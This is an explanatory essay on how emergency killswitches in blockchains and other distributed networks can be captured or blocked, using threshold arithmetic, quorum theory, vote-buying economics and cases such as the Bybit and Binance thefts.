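# Killswitches as an attack surface in distributed networks

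## What a killswitch in a distributed network is and how it can be attacked

A killswitch is a mechanism that stops all or part of a system in an emergency. Nuclear reactors and stock exchanges have them, and so do many blockchains and the financial applications that run on them. A distributed network is a system that many separate parties run together and none controls alone. Adding a killswitch means somebody must hold the power to stop the network, and anyone who can bribe, rob or outvote that holder gains the power too. *Killswitch Protocols* (Alston, Killian and David), a survey of stopping mechanisms from assembly lines to online organisations, describes the killswitch as a "unique attack vector" for hostile interests that gain enough influence inside a distributed system.

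An adversary can attack a killswitch by capturing it or blocking it. Capture means gaining enough control of the switch to trigger it against the will of the people it serves. Blocking means preventing the holders from triggering it when they legitimately need to, or stopping it from working after they trigger it.

### The parts of a switch

Every killswitch has a condition that calls for a stop and a holder, the person, group or program that decides whether the condition has been met. A signal carries the decision to the machines that act on it, and a procedure restarts them afterwards. According to Alston and colleagues, the first nuclear killswitch was a man with an axe standing beside a rope. If the reaction ran out of control, he would cut the rope to drop a control rod into the reactor.

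The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from January 2027, sets out what the stop button on an ordinary machine must do. People must be able to see the button and reach it quickly. It must work at all times and in every mode, and nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, only permit a restart.

These rules assume that one firm owns both the button and the machine, that a wire connects them, and that the factory gate limits who can reach the button. Under the regulation, remote-controlled machines must also respond only to their intended control unit and stop automatically if they detect no validation signal within a set time. In a distributed network, the computers belong to different operators, often in different countries, and each computer has to receive the same stop signal, recognise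 it as genuine and act on it. Designers also have to specify who or what can trigger the killswitch, since they cannot leave a button for whoever is nearest to press. Alston and colleagues place the options on a spectrum from fully automatic triggers, through a chief executive or a council, to a referendum.

### Some blockchain terms

Many of the best-documented switches of this kind belong to blockchains. A blockchain is a record of transactions stored in linked blocks and copied across many computers. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, describes blockchains as ledgers that resist tampering and make it evident. Some blockchains are open to anyone, while others admit only approved participants.

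On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, operators called validators use their computers to check and order transactions, and no central office decides which ones count. According to ethereum.org's page *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, a validator deposits 32 ETH, the chain's own currency, and the network can destroy some or all of the deposit if the validator cheats. This deposit, called a stake, gives the validator's vote its weight. A block becomes final, meaning nobody can reverse it without enormous loss, once validators with at least two-thirds of all stake have backed it. Validators with one-third of the stake can therefore prevent blocks from becoming final.

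A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that runs when a transaction triggers it. Blockchain lending markets and exchanges are made of these programs. In *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2022) describe the usual way to make a smart contract stoppable. Its developer includes an emergency-stop function that certain privileged parties can use to pause or end the contract. Those parties prove who they are with private keys, which are secret numbers used to sign transactions. Designers who do not want to trust one person's key use a multisig, an account or contract that acts only when a threshold of key holders has signed. For example, a 4-of-5 multisig acts when any four of its five key holders have signed.

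A governance token is a tradable token that carries votes on a protocol's rules. An organisation that decides by such votes is called a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, notes that one token generally counts as one vote. Liu and colleagues explain that one vote per person would not work because one person can open any number of accounts. Counting tokens avoids this problem but allows an attacker to borrow a large number of tokens, vote with them and return them when the vote ends.

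A fork is an update to the blockchain's software. NIST (2018) distinguishes soft forks, which let updated and non-updated users keep working together, from hard forks, which do not. If enough people refuse a hard fork, the network splits in two. This happened in 2016, after an attacker took more than $60 million worth of tokens from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum. A hard fork reversed the theft, and the people who rejected the fork continued the old chain as Ethereum Classic.

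### Capture and blocking in an invented network

Suppose ten ferry companies run a blockchain where a smart contract holds passengers' prepaid fares. Each company runs one validator with a tenth of the stake, and a block counts only when validators with two-thirds of the stake have voted for it, here seven of the ten. A council of five can, with four signatures, pause the contract and send all ten validators a message to halt. The holders of a tradable governance token elect the council. The agreed ground for a stop is a theft of fares in progress.

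A bridge owner wants to capture this switch because the bridge would earn more tolls if the ferries could not sell tickets. A thief who has found a flaw in the fare contract wants to block the switch while emptying the contract.

Both attackers could start with the holder of the switch. The bridge owner has to bribe four council members, but the thief needs only two, because two refusals leave three signatures and the switch requires four. Stealing keys achieves the same result without anyone's consent. NIST counts keys and signing workflows among the most valuable targets on public blockchains, and reports that attackers increasingly trick legitimate signers into approving malicious transactions. The bridge owner might therefore get four honest members to sign a pause that they took for routine maintenance. The thief would only need to destroy two keys.

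Either of them could also ignore the present council and elect another. Buying tokens brings the votes attached to them, and votes can sometimes be bought separately. *SoK* describes services where holders deposit tokens in a pool and earn fees from people who want to use the voting rights. Where holders have delegated their votes to a few representatives, bribing the representatives may be much cheaper.

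Something close to this happened in July 2024 at Compound, a lending protocol. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) recounts that 29 wallet addresses had bought large amounts of the governance token over the previous four months. Forum members suspected that the attackers held about 325,000 tokens, but the actual total was more than 680,000. The attackers' first two proposals failed, and each new attempt drew fewer votes against it. On the third, they voted late, with the last vote eight minutes before the close. An election to the ferry council would be open to the same method, though these attackers were not after a killswitch. Compound's voters responded by appointing a vetoer who could cancel such proposals, which is a sensible repair but adds another switch whose holder could be corrupted.

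If the ferry companies replaced the council's judgement with an automatic trigger, such as a pause whenever withdrawals pass a certain rate, bribery would no longer work and attackers would target the trigger instead. The bridge owner could cause a pause by creating withdrawals that look like a theft, and the thief could avoid one by stealing slowly.

A thief can jam the signal by cutting the links between the council and the validators, so that the halt message never arrives. Jamming could also help the bridge owner if the ferry companies had copied the European rule for remote-controlled machines and made validators stop when the council's regular signal goes missing. Cutting the links would then stop the network. The rule is sound for a crane whose operator has lost contact, but on a network with hostile outsiders it lets anyone who can interrupt the traffic stop the network. Liu and colleagues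 describe a cruder version, in which regulators have internet providers block a blockchain's traffic, freezing the whole chain without a built-in switch.

A genuine halt message may arrive and still have no effect, because each validator's operator can change the software that receives it. If the thief persuades seven of the ten companies to ignore the message, the network keeps producing blocks. The bridge owner can halt the network without the council by persuading just four companies to stop their validators, because the remaining six are one short of the required seven.

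Operators' freedom to disregard instructions can also protect a network. *Proof-of-stake (PoS)* points out that Ethereum's honest validators could keep building on their own chain and ignore an attacker's fork, or expel the attacker and destroy the attacker's stake. Ethereum also has an automatic remedy for a minority that blocks finality. When the chain has gone more than four epochs (about 26 minutes) without finality, the software drains the stake of validators who are not voting with the majority, until the rest again make up two-thirds. This rule applies whether those validators are sabotaging the network or obeying a lawful order. If validators with 40% of the stake halted on such an order and the rest did not, those who halted would lose stake.

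The last part, restarting, is easy to overlook. Liu and colleagues note that all valid transactions wait until a person reactivates a frozen system. Someone who has seized the killswitch can therefore prolong a short pause by refusing to lift it. Four ferry companies can also, by declining to come back online, prolong a pause that everyone agreed was justified. The thief wants the system restarted before anyone has repaired the flaw.

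### Unpopular decisions by the lawful holder

Suppose instead that four members of the council see odd withdrawals, pause the fare contract in good faith and turn out to be wrong. Passengers are stranded and furious, but nobody has captured the killswitch. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) collects real interventions in which a token's issuer used a power it had kept for itself. Circle, the issuer of the dollar-backed token USDC, blocked addresses connected with Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the trail of payments. World Liberty Financial blacklisted the investor Justin Sun, with about 107 million dollars at stake. People may object strongly to the holder's judgement in such cases, or to the holder having the power at all.

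Whether the use of a killswitch is an attack is better judged by consent than by legality: the people whom the switch serves must have given the power to whoever used it, and that person must have decided freely. Buying tokens on the open market usually breaks no rule of a DAO, and Alston and colleagues describe groups that stayed within the rules while buying enough tokens to vote themselves money from DAO treasuries. A council can pass the consent test even if it is mistaken, but not if it has been bribed. The test also applies to blocking. A council member who withholds a signature out of honest doubt is doing the job, even though the refusal looks exactly like a bribed one from outside. The test stops working when people disagree about whom the switch serves. Most ferry passengers own no governance tokens, so a purchase of votes that suits every token holder may still leave the passengers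 stranded. Alston and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty when they write that the justification for using a killswitch tends to lie in the eye of the beholder.

### Safety and liveness

In computer science terms, stopping a system gives up liveness to preserve safety. Informally, a safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens, and a liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually does. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) credit the distinction to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work and make it precise. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property *P* as the set of runs that satisfy it.

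- *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has some finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*. The bad thing has a definite moment, and nothing undoes it.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning whatever has at least one continuation that puts the whole run in *P*. However badly things have gone so far, the good thing can still come.

Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For the ferry network, the safety property would include "nobody withdraws another passenger's fare", and the liveness property would include "every valid payment eventually goes through".

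A system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties but never does anything good, as the programming newsletter Computer Things observes. Triggering a killswitch likewise prevents further harm by stopping useful work. While the fare contract is paused, the thief can take nothing more from it, but passengers can't pay. An attacker who captures the killswitch can stop the system when there is no danger, and one who blocks it keeps the system running while the harm continues.

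Formally, a liveness property requires only that something happens eventually, so a pause of a week, or even a year, doesn't violate it as long as the system can resume and then deliver. But "every payment clears within an hour" is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, because it fails at an identifiable moment. A stop that prevents a theft can therefore break other safety requirements if it lasts too long, which is one reason control over the restart matters so much.

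### Scope and holder

The harm a stop does depends on how much it stops. Elem and Talmon classify emergency mechanisms by five levels of scope and three kinds of holder. A key group is a fixed set of people with keys. A delegated body is a council or committee with limited emergency powers, often with a duty to report and answer for its decisions afterwards. A full vote puts the question to token holders or validators at large, and this category also includes the loose coordination that precedes a fork. The examples below come from their classification.

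| Scope | What stops | Example | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | The whole chain | BNB Chain's halt during a 570-million-dollar exploit, October 2022 | Key group |
| Asset | One token, whoever owns it | Freeze by the Gnosis Bridge Board, November 2025 | Delegated body |
| Protocol | One application | Shutdown of Beanstalk, a stablecoin protocol, April 2022 | Key group |
| Module | One function of an application | MakerDAO's pause of its USDC exchange facility, March 2023 | Full vote |
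| Account | Particular addresses | Action on 162 million dollars stolen from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui chain, May 2025 | Delegated body for the freeze, then a full vote for the recovery |

The last row shows that one incident can involve several holders. The technical form of a switch does not determine which kind of holder it has. The ferry council signs through a multisig, as a key group would, but it is a delegated body because token holders elected it for a stated purpose and can replace it.

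One system can contain switches at several levels. Alston and colleagues call these nested killswitches and give the example of stock markets, where an exchange can suspend a single share or all trading, and a government can close the market altogether. A narrower switch affects fewer bystanders and gives less power to an attacker who captures it. However, its lawful holder needs more information, because freezing a thief's account requires identifying it, whereas halting a chain requires knowing only that something is wrong. Elem and Talmon see a trade-off between speed and acceptance in the choice of who holds the switch. A few people with keys can respond quickly but will attract suspicion for doing so, whereas a full vote has more legitimacy but may finish after the money is gone.

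## The theory of capturing and blocking a shared switch

When control of a killswitch is shared broadly, a full vote may finish after the money has gone. Alston and colleagues write that killswitches would be far easier to design if this delay were the only drawback. They worry more that widening the power to stop a system also opens that power to people who want to harm the system.

Alston and colleagues compare nuclear launch codes with shares in a listed company. An enemy cannot legitimately obtain launch codes, so they have to subvert or coerce someone who holds them. Anyone can buy shares, so an investor who opposes everything a company's managers are doing can lawfully buy enough to take control. Alston and colleagues concede that some people will welcome this, since anyone who sides with activist shareholders will want control to be open to purchase. But this also lets buyers take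 control whatever their intentions.

They conclude that representation and exposure to adversaries rise together, and that designers cannot remove the connection. They do not recommend narrow control everywhere, because representative governments have generally outperformed autocracies and members give more to a system they regard as legitimate. They see a case for central control when using the switch has massive consequences, when there is very little time, or when only specialists can tell whether a stop is justified.

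Alston and colleagues' evidence from blockchains is the treasury raids mentioned earlier, which affected DAOs including Rook and Mango. They name Risk Free Value Raiders as one group of raiders. The tokens that swung the funding votes cost less than the votes paid out. They also count a treasury as a killswitch that DAOs often do not want, since losing the common money can end the organisation.

They even offer a defence of the raiders, arguing that a treasury pays for managers who exercise authority over everyone else, so emptying it removes the managers' power and leaves the organisation more truly decentralised. They still disapprove of the raiders' motives. Their essay gives no prices or vote counts for either raid, so Rook and Mango illustrate the method well but are poor evidence of how often it is profitable.

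### Whether control is for sale

Unlike launch codes, shares have many holders and are sold on a market. Either difference could explain why shares are easier for an adversary to get. Telling the two explanations apart requires cases where many people hold a switch that nobody can buy, or where few people hold one that is for sale.

Alston and colleagues themselves describe a case of wide control, in which every worker on the assembly line in Toyota's car plants could stop the whole line. Stops were very expensive and restarting took a long time, so on the bow theory this should have been a dangerously exposed switch. Yet they report that it contributed significantly to Toyota's success against American car makers, because the people nearest to a fault could act on it. An outsider could not buy a place on the line, since Toyota chose who worked there. Alston and colleagues suspect that the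 arrangement works only where managers and workers trust each other, which again suggests that who holds the switch and how the company treats them matter more than how many people hold it.

A company with one majority owner is the opposite case. Control is very narrow, yet a single sale transfers all of it. A lone key holder who takes bribes is in a similar position.

A passage in the essay is also hard to reconcile with the bow. Citing Rafael Fernández's work on swarms, Alston and colleagues say that perfectly distributed control defies central command and is therefore hard to capture. Asparouhova (2023), in *Dangerous Protocols*, makes a related point about protocols, by which she means procedures that coordinate people without a central owner. She writes that open resistance from inside tends to fail because there is no clear authority to overthrow. Adding a killswitch to a network creates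 such an authority. The network is exposed because a large group shares one decisive switch and strangers can buy their way into the group.

The bow still describes open blockchains fairly well. They count votes by token because they cannot reliably count people, and tokens can be traded, so widening the vote does put it up for sale. Vetting the voters would prevent this, but would make the vetter the target for corruption. The ten ferry companies know one another, so they could spread a switch among all ten without selling any part of it.

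### How many holders it takes

With the market closed, an attacker can still use bribery, theft or deception. How well the switch resists these attacks depends on the number of holders, *n*, and the threshold, *t*, which is the number who must sign before the switch works.

An adversary who wants to trigger the switch needs *t* holders. One who wants to prevent a stop has to leave fewer than *t* willing and able to sign, which means at most *t* − 1. The adversary must therefore control the remaining *n* − (*t* − 1) holders, or *n* − *t* + 1. Adding the two requirements gives

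*t* + (*n* − *t* + 1) = *n* + 1.

With a fixed number of holders, each additional holder needed to capture the switch reduces the number needed to block it by one. Under the ferry council's 4-of-5 rule, capturing the switch takes four members and blocking it takes two, for a total of six. A 3-of-5 rule would require three members for each, which is the same total. Only a larger council would raise the total.

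To turn the counts into probabilities, suppose a switch has seven holders and an adversary controls each of them with 10% probability, independently of the others. The chance of controlling exactly *j* holders is C(7, *j*) × 0.1^*j* × 0.9^(7−*j*), where C(7, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* holders from seven. For four holders this is 35 × 0.0001 × 0.729, or about 0.255%. Adding the much smaller chances for five, six and seven gives a 0.27% chance of controlling at least four. This table gives the results of the same calculation for every threshold.

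| Rule | Needed to capture | Chance of capture | Needed to block | Chance of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-7 | 1 | 52% | 7 | 0.00001% |
| 2-of-7 | 2 | 15% | 6 | 0.0006% |
| 3-of-7 | 3 | 2.6% | 5 | 0.018% |
| 4-of-7 | 4 | 0.27% | 4 | 0.27% |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 0.018% | 3 | 2.6% |
| 6-of-7 | 6 | 0.0006% | 2 | 15% |
| 7-of-7 | 7 | 0.00001% | 1 | 52% |

Toyota's line belongs in the top row. One malicious worker could have stopped it, but an adversary would have had to silence everybody who saw a serious fault to keep it running. A strike, which Alston and colleagues also treat as a killswitch, belongs near the bottom. It works only if a large part of the workforce walks out, so an employer can defeat it by persuading enough people to keep working. Unions fine members who keep working, which in effect makes blocking more expensive.

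In the table, capture and blocking each have a 10% chance with a single holder. A 4-of-7 group cuts both to about 0.27%, and an 11-of-21 group would cut them to roughly 0.00014%. Spreading control in this example makes the switch safer against both attacks, which is the reverse of what Alston and colleagues predict. The reasoning is the same as in Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, where a majority of fairly reliable jurors is more reliable than any one of them. As with unreliable jurors, adding holders makes the switch less safe if the adversary controls each one with a probability above one half.

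New holders may also be less careful than the old one. If an adversary has a 1% chance of corrupting a specialist and a 20% chance of corrupting each member of a 4-of-7 group, the specialist alone is the better guardian, because the adversary captures the group 3.3% of the time. Organisations that widen control by recruiting volunteers could easily raise the risk of capture in this way.

The bow theory still holds in a narrower sense. The chance that the adversary controls at least one holder rises from 10% with one holder to 52% with seven. Under a 4-of-7 rule, one corrupted holder cannot trigger or block the switch alone, but can see the others' messages, learn who they are and when they are away, and perhaps send them files they will open.

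The best threshold depends on how much damage each mistake would do. If an unnecessary stop loses an hour's trading and a missed one loses everything in the contract, 2-of-7 or 3-of-7 makes sense. Alston and colleagues note that some stops are irreversible, and for those a high threshold is easier to defend. The two mistakes are seldom equally bad, but a designer who picks 4-of-7 because it looks balanced has assumed that they are.

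### Holders who do not answer

We have assumed so far that every holder whom the adversary does not control signs promptly when a stop is needed, but real holders sleep, travel and lose their phones. A missing signature has the same effect as a refusal, so absent holders count towards blocking even if nobody has corrupted them, though they don't count towards capture.

Suppose an honest holder fails to respond in time on one occasion in five. The chance that any given holder does not sign is then 10% plus a fifth of the remaining 90%, or 28%. Under the 4-of-7 rule, the chance that a necessary stop fails rises from 0.27% to about 10%, while the chance of capture stays at 0.27%. Under the 6-of-7 rule, which looks extremely secure against capture, the stop fails 63% of the time.

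Absences also lower the threshold at which the risks of capture and failure are roughly equal. With these figures, that threshold is now three of seven, which gives a 2.6% chance of capture and a 2.1% chance of failure. A group that weighs both risks equally should set its threshold below a majority, and how far below depends on how often its members are unreachable.

The one-in-five figure is an average, and an attacker can choose when to strike. A thief who strikes during a public holiday, or at night in the time zone where most of the holders live, will find far more of them unavailable than usual. If the theft is over in twenty minutes, a holder who needs an hour to sign is effectively absent too.

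### One failure that reaches every holder

The table's more serious weakness is its assumption that corrupting one holder makes it no easier to corrupt the next. If all seven holders use the same program to read and sign requests, an adversary who corrupts that program controls them all. If the chance of that is 1%, the chance of capture at 4-of-7 becomes 1% + 99% × 0.27%, or about 1.27%, nearly five times the earlier figure. At 6-of-7 it rises from 0.0006% to just over 1%, an increase of more than 1,500 times. Raising the threshold or adding holders who use the same program cannot bring the chance below 1%.

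The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit shows how this can happen. The attackers took about $1.5 billion in virtual assets on or about 21 February 2025, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). The assets were in a cold wallet, one whose owner keeps the keys offline, and several people had to sign any transfer out of it. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) traces the loss to the signing interface, a compromised version of the widely used tool Safe{Wallet}. The interface misrepresented a transaction, and the signers approved it.

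All the signers' signatures were genuine. The signers relied on the same display, so the attackers needed only one deception, and the effective threshold was one. If each signer had checked the transaction on an unrelated system, the attackers would have needed to deceive each of them separately. The method would work equally well outside payments, for example against a council that reads its halt requests through one interface.

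Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, lost far more in October 2026. *Как хакеры украли $6,3 млрд в криптовалюте*, The Geek's short Russian account of the company's report, explains that Binance's hot wallet (one connected to the internet) used multi-party computation (MPC). In MPC, several machines hold shares of a key and produce a signature together, and no machine ever holds the whole key. This protects well against someone who steals one machine's share, but offers no protection if an attacker controls a trusted server and the machines will sign whatever it sends them.

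The evidence so far suggests that the attacker used Binance's private keys without stealing them. Binance found no sign that the keys had leaked. Heffernan's *Binance* (2026) reports that TRM Labs found the company's wallets had produced valid signatures for the attacker on one blockchain after another. Richard Teng, Binance's co-chief executive, said that the transfers did not pass through the normal approval controls (The Korea Times, *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist*, 2026). The security firm Trail of Bits concludes in *After Binance, check what your signing systems can approve* (2026) that keeping a key safe from theft is not enough, because an attacker who takes over a server that may ask for signatures can use the key where it is.

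As at Bybit, one compromised component made a divided key useless, but here no group of people had to be fooled into approving the transfers. Binance is also a single company, so its loss is evidence about shared tools but little evidence of how well independent organisations would protect a switch they held jointly.

Independence can also fail gradually, as the attackers' route into Binance shows. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) dates the first compromise to June, when a wallet engineer downloaded a tampered installer. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the affected credentials, but by then the attackers had learned about the engineer's role and his colleagues. In September a fake recruiter tricked another employee into opening a malicious coding assignment. On 20 October the attackers used that employee's computer and one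 of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two more engineers' devices, and nine days later they used stolen credentials to launch the theft. The first compromise looked contained, but it helped the attackers choose later targets, and a calculation that multiplies separate 10% chances leaves out that connection.

Binance also had trouble stopping the theft. On Ethereum, the attackers had made a wallet sign a delegation, a standing instruction that lets another program act for the account until the wallet's own key cancels it. Trail of Bits explains that the delegation allowed repeated transfers without further signatures from Binance, even of money that arrived after the first theft. Cancelling the delegation was in effect a killswitch. According to The Geek, the company said it could not cancel at once because MPC left it without a single key to do so. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’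 led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) likewise reports that the company lost valuable time working out special procedures for revoking access during the attack.

Dividing the key did not prevent capture, and it then delayed the remedy. A prepared and rehearsed procedure might have avoided the delay, so MPC itself may not be at fault. But the episode shows that *n* − *t* + 1 understates how easily a stop can fail, because Binance had every holder on its side and still could not act quickly enough. The first transfers took almost $400 million, and after they set off an alert, another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left. In total, $6.34 billion left, most of it within about twenty minutes.

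Companies with concentrated switches of their own recovered part of the money. The Korea Times reports that Tether, which issues a dollar-backed token, froze nearly $1.57 billion linked to the theft and that Circle froze more than $800 million. Each issuer can freeze its own token without anyone else's signature. Binance later put the amount frozen or intercepted at about $2.85 billion, or 45% of what it had lost. This is the strongest case for narrow control, but an attacker who captured an issuer's freeze power could use it just as fast.

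Blockchain validators can share a point of failure too, because many of them may run the same software. Trail of Bits similarly argues that a flaw affecting many voting machines could let one person decide an election, whereas tampering with paper ballots across a country takes many people and attracts attention. Ten ferry companies running the same validator program would be exposed in the same way, despite having separate owners.

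### Why a third can block and two-thirds can decide

Validators face a harder problem than a council, whose signatures all go to one contract where anyone can count them. Validators have no common place to count, so each has to work out from messages what the others have decided, and a dishonest validator can send contradictory messages to different validators. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease named this the Byzantine generals problem in 1982, describing generals who must agree by messenger on a battle plan although some are traitors. A network solves it if the honest members always reach the same decision.

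The ferry network is the right size for working out how many votes should settle a question when up to three of its ten companies may be dishonest.

- More than seven is too many. The three dishonest companies may never vote, and the others cannot tell a saboteur's silence from a slow connection. If the rule required eight votes, three silent companies could stop the network.
- Fewer than seven is too few. Any two groups of six among ten companies have at least two members in common. If the common members are dishonest, they can vote "halt" with one group and "carry on" with the other, and the network has then reached two contradictory decisions, each with enough votes.
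- Seven works. Two groups of seven have at least four members in common, and no more than three of those are dishonest. At least one honest company would have had to vote both ways, which an honest company does not do.

With *n* validators, of whom *f* may be dishonest, the number of votes required, *q*, must satisfy two conditions. The honest validators must be able to reach *q* on their own, so *q* ≤ *n* − *f*. Any two groups of *q* validators must share more than *f* members, so 2*q* − *n* > *f*. Both conditions can hold only if *n* > 3*f*. Such a network can therefore tolerate dishonesty by just under a third of its members, and about two-thirds must agree before it can decide anything.

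On a proof-of-stake chain the same fractions apply to stake, which is why Ethereum needs two-thirds of it to make a block final. The share needed to decide and the share needed to block add up to the whole. The corresponding counts, *t* and *n* − *t* + 1, add up to *n* + 1, but the extra unit is negligible when measured in stake.

If more than a third of validators are dishonest, they may be able to get contradictory blocks approved as well as prevent agreement. Suppose four of the ten ferry companies are dishonest. Two groups of seven may have only those four in common, so the four can vote for a different block in each group, provided they keep the honest companies in the two groups from communicating in time. On Ethereum this would be expensive, because a double vote leaves signed evidence and the network destroys stake as a penalty. Validators that stay silent to prevent agreement leave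 no such proof and lose less money at first.

The share of stake needed to capture or block a killswitch depends on how the network halts. If the chain itself must finalise the decision to halt, capturing the switch takes two-thirds of the stake and blocking it takes just over one-third. If the network halts because validators stop voting, as in the ferry network, capturing the switch takes just over one-third and blocking it takes two-thirds. Every network that decides by two-thirds therefore contains a killswitch with a threshold of about one-third, even if nobody meant to build one. Giving a council emergency powers adds another switch without removing this one.

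The fractions are also shares of stake, not people. If three operators each run validators with 12% of the stake, together they hold 36% and can block every decision. A chain with thousands of validators may still depend on three companies acting independently.

### The price of a bought vote

Stake and governance tokens are both for sale, so an attacker with enough money does not need to corrupt or deceive anyone. Whether buying control makes sense depends on what the attacker gains from the shutdown and how much of the purchase price comes back afterwards. If *V* is the number of votes needed, *P* the average price paid for each, *R* the price at which the attacker can sell them later, and *F* all other costs, including fees and the risk of prosecution, the attack pays when

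gain > *V* × (*P* − *R*) + *F*.

The gain can come from a short position, which is a bet that a price will fall. It can also be a ransom for restarting the network, if the attacker also controls the restart, or extra business for a rival, such as the bridge owner.

Suppose there are ten million ferry tokens at a dollar each, and token holders can order a halt directly by a simple majority of the votes cast. The bridge owner expects a long halt to bring in an extra $1 million in tolls. Normally a fifth of the tokens vote, and all of those would oppose the halt, so the bridge owner needs to buy slightly more than two million tokens from people who would not have voted. If the price falls to 60 cents after the halt, reselling the tokens leaves a loss of about $800,000 and the attack makes a profit of about $200,000. With a turnout of 10%, the loss on the tokens would be about $400,000 and the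 profit about $600,000. At 40%, the loss on the tokens would be about $1.6 million, which is more than the extra tolls, so the attack would lose money.

Turnout affects this kind of vote differently from a council with a fixed threshold. When four of seven council members must sign, an absent member can only make a stop less likely, which helps the thief. If, instead, a majority of the votes cast decides, absent token holders reduce the number of votes an attacker has to buy, which helps the bridge owner as well as the thief.

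The attacker would probably lose more than the example's 40 cents per token (*P* − *R*), because buying a fifth of all tokens drives the price up and selling them all at once drives it down. Buying slowly, as the attackers at Compound did, reduces the price increase.

The difference between *P* and *R* quantifies the usual defence of token voting. Voters who damage a network also reduce the value of their own tokens, so those with the most votes have the most to lose. This defence is reasonable as long as voters own the tokens they vote with and have no larger bet against the network.

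A short position removes that protection. If the bridge owner holds two million tokens and has shorted five million, a 40-cent drop in the price loses $800,000 on the holding and earns $2 million on the short. The halt is then profitable even if no extra cars cross the bridge. Company lawyers use the term "empty voting" for voting with shares whose losses fall on someone else, and they regard it as a problem in stock markets too. However, someone has to take the other side of the short, and few small tokens have a market deep enough for one this large.

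Borrowing the tokens works even where nobody will take such a bet. The lender bears the fall in price, and the attacker pays only interest. Borrowing two million dollars' worth of tokens for a week at 10% a year costs about $3,800, compared with a loss of $800,000 from buying and reselling them. Lenders normally demand collateral, which the attacker must have but gets back. A flash loan, which the borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction, needs no collateral, but it helps only where votes take effect immediately, as at Beanstalk. Those who hold tokens for other people can vote with them without borrowing anything, as exchanges did with customers' deposits at Steem.

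An attacker may spend even less by buying votes and leaving the tokens with their owners. A passenger with $1,000 in ferry tokens might stand to lose $400 if the halt went through. If her vote has a one in ten thousand chance of deciding the outcome, selling it costs her four cents in expected losses, so she gains by accepting a dollar. Every other holder can reason the same way, and together they may sell control for a small fraction of what they stand to lose. The pools of votes for hire described earlier make such sales easy to arrange, and a token's market value is then a poor guide to the cost of capturing what its votes control.

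The raiders at Rook and Mango took treasury money that a vote released, so anyone with enough capital could profit, up to the amount in the treasury. Using a killswitch to halt a network releases no money, so only someone with an interest outside the network profits from it, which should mean fewer potential attackers. But a DAO's members can see how much is in its treasury, and they cannot know how many bets people have placed against its token or what a rival would pay to see it stopped. This makes it hard to check a claim that a switch would cost more to capture than anyone could gain.

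The thief's calculation is simpler, because a thief who blocks a halt gains whatever remains in the fare contract. If a halt needs a simple majority and honest token holders cast two million votes for it, the thief needs two million votes against it to block it. If it needs two-thirds, slightly more than one million votes against it are enough. A two-thirds rule that a DAO adopts to protect itself from the bridge owner therefore roughly halves the thief's cost of blocking a halt.

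## Security analyses of switches in internet routing, domain names and electricity meters

Governments often switch off the internet, nearly always inside their own borders. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance*, a summary of the digital-rights group's annual count, lists 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the highest total on record, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95 and India had 65. Governments can shut down the internet without breaking into anything. *Internet Kill Switches Demystified* (2017), by Rothenberger, Asoni and colleagues, describes how Egypt, Libya, Syria and Iraq did so through their control over state-run internet providers.

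The total depends on what counts as a shutdown. Access Now includes blocks of single services, and its count contains 31 blocks of Facebook and 27 of WhatsApp, according to Business Standard's *India records 65 internet shutdowns in 2025, among top globally*. The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* tracker lists only 96 shutdowns in 14 countries since January 2025. Even Access Now's figure may be far too low for Russia, where the group catalogued 17 domestic shutdowns but has indications of hundreds or thousands.

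Many shutdowns have no end date. At the start of 2026, 75 were still running in 33 countries, up from 54 in 26 countries a year earlier. *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports that indefinite shutdowns are increasing every year.

Shutdowns from outside are much rarer. In *Rising repression meets global resistance*, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) attribute 18 of the 313, about 6%, to perpetrators outside the affected place. Schneier on Security's *How Governments Turn the Internet into a Weapon* (2025) gives 25 for 2024. At least one of the 18 looks like a side effect, since Cameroon shut down its own internet and the Central African Republic lost service downstream. The wartime methods Rosson and Anthonio list are mostly physical, including air strikes on power and telecommunications equipment, jamming and the seizure of satellite terminals, but they also mention cyberattacks.

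Rothenberger and colleagues asked whether a government could remotely cut another country off from the internet by misusing the systems that authenticate domain names and internet routes.

### How DNSSEC signs domain names

Computers find one another by numerical addresses, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into those addresses. The root zone, at the top of the DNS hierarchy, points to the operators of .com, .uk and the other top-level domains, and their zones point to the individual domains below. Internet providers and others run servers called resolvers, which follow this chain for users. The original DNS had no way to check an answer, so anyone who slipped in a false reply could send users to the wrong machine.

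DNSSEC (DNS Security Extensions) adds signatures to DNS records. Each zone's operator holds a zone signing key, which signs the ordinary records, and a key signing key, which signs the list of the zone's keys. The parent zone's operator publishes a signed fingerprint of the zone's key signing key. To check example.com, a resolver uses its stored copy of the root's public key to verify the fingerprint of .com's key, then uses .com's key to verify the fingerprint of example.com's key.

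This chain gives the operator of each zone power over the zones below it. Whoever controls the upper zone's signing key can publish a fingerprint that does not match the lower zone's real key. Resolvers that check signatures will then reject the lower zone's genuine answers as forgeries, and their users will be unable to look up any name in that zone or below it.

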